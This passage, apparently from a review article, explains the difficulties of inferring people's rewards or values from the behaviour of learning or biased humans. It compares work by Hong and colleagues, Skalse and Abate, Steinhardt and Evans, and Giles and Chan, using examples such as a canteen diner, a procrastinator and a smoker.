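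In a test with human data, the researchers recorded ten people playing the game and trained a program to imitate the whole group. They then gave the observer a series of models, from a near-optimal player to the imitation. The error in the inferred reward fell as the model approached the imitation. This is encouraging, but every model in the series was a mixture of the near-optimal player and the imitation, which served as the correct model. A researcher trying to improve a model of real people could also move it in a wrong direction.

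The two groups reach different conclusions partly because they consider different sets of possible rewards. In Lunar Lander, the unknown reward was a single number, and Hong and colleagues assume in their theory that the data identify a unique reward. Skalse and Abate allow much larger sets, including rewards that behaviour cannot distinguish. They also criticise the use of squared error, because the squared error between two very small rewards can be small even if they rank every policy in opposite orders. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that better measures exist and that they do not account for indistinguishable rewards.

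### Learning the error from data

An observer could try to learn a person's biases instead of assuming them. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues proposed doing this in 2019 with demonstrations from several similar tasks, but concluded that it was difficult without prior knowledge, according to Hong and colleagues. Armstrong and Mindermann, citing an early version of the work, say the method starts with a flexible planner that is close to Boltzmann-rational and adjusts it to fit the behaviour of a systematically irrational demonstrator.

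That starting point is itself an assumption about people. Without such an assumption, many different rewards could explain the behaviour equally well if the planner is flexible, as Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies. Reddy and colleagues avoided part of this problem in Lunar Lander by first watching people attempt tasks with known rewards. An observer could do the same with a learner, as long as the person learns the new task in a similar way.

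### Better predictions, wrong values

Steinhardt and Evans argue, in an essay on the AI Alignment Forum, that an observer who compares several learning models and keeps the one that predicts best can infer the wrong values. Suppose someone does a boring task for 99 days to reach a goal on day 100. A model in which they enjoy boring tasks predicts 99 per cent of their actions. A model that includes the goal could predict all of them, but a few small mistakes would make it less accurate than the wrong model.

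The canteen example has the same problem. An observer that assumes the diner has always preferred A predicts 99 of the 100 meals correctly and misses only the one order of B, which is the main sign that the diner was learning.

Steinhardt and Evans also simulated an observer of Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task and does it on the last day. After six days, an observer that assumed near-optimal choice was confident that she didn't care about the task. When she did it, the observer inferred that her choices were mostly random and returned to roughly its original estimate of how much she cared. An observer that allowed for hyperbolic discounting never became confident that she didn't care.

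One response is that a correct model should make better detailed predictions, such as which parts of a boring task a person will do most carefully. Steinhardt and Evans accept that this is reasonable but point to language modelling, where simple models of word sequences had predicted text better than models based on grammar. Testing a model in new conditions would help in some cases. For example, if a shortcut to the goal appeared on day 50, the person would take it, but a model in which they enjoy the task would predict that they keep doing it.

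Even these tests might not be enough. Steinhardt and Evans describe a smoker who would continue even if an effective treatment existed, perhaps because he denies the health risks or expects to relapse. A model in which he values smoking could therefore pass the tests. Steinhardt and Evans suggest giving more weight to choices people make after careful thought or a trial period, but turning this into a reliable method remains difficult.

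### Which parts can be approximate

Skalse and Abate's condition also covers learners, because it can apply to a whole sequence of choices. A Boltzmann learner whose estimates start at zero behaves the same with β = 4 as with β = 2 and rewards twice as large. A wrong β therefore only rescales the inferred rewards, as long as the observer considers rewards of the rescaled size. Giles and Chan always gave the observer the correct β, but their results suggest that an error in β may matter less for learning models than for stationary ones.

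Equal optimism about every option can also be harmless. Suppose a newcomer to a town expects every café to be worth 1, then judges each by its average after visiting it. If two cafés turn out to be worth 0.6 and 0.8, the newcomer chooses the same way as someone who expected zero and found them worth −0.4 and −0.2. An observer that assumes the newcomer expected zero underestimates both values by 1 but gets the difference between them right. But if a friend has recommended one café, the newcomer will favour it before visiting either, and the observer may mistake the recommendation for a preference.

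The value of λ can be approximate too, at least in Giles and Chan's grid. When the learner uses confidence widths and the observer doesn't know a constant in the width, the observer loses only the scale of the gaps. It is more important to be right about whether the person is learning, which options they know about and what makes them switch. Chan and colleagues' results suggest that the reason for switching matters especially when the observer also acts.

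The observer also needs to know how much evidence the person requires before giving up on an option. A greedy diner can abandon B after one bad serving, but a learner that uses successive elimination would drop B that quickly only if it were far worse than A. An observer that assumed the greedy diner used successive elimination would therefore greatly underrate B. If the observer doesn't know which rule the person follows, it could assign prior probabilities to several rules and infer the rule along with the reward, as Giles and Chan suggest. After seeing one order of B and 99 of A, it could then still allow that the person gave up on B because of bad luck.
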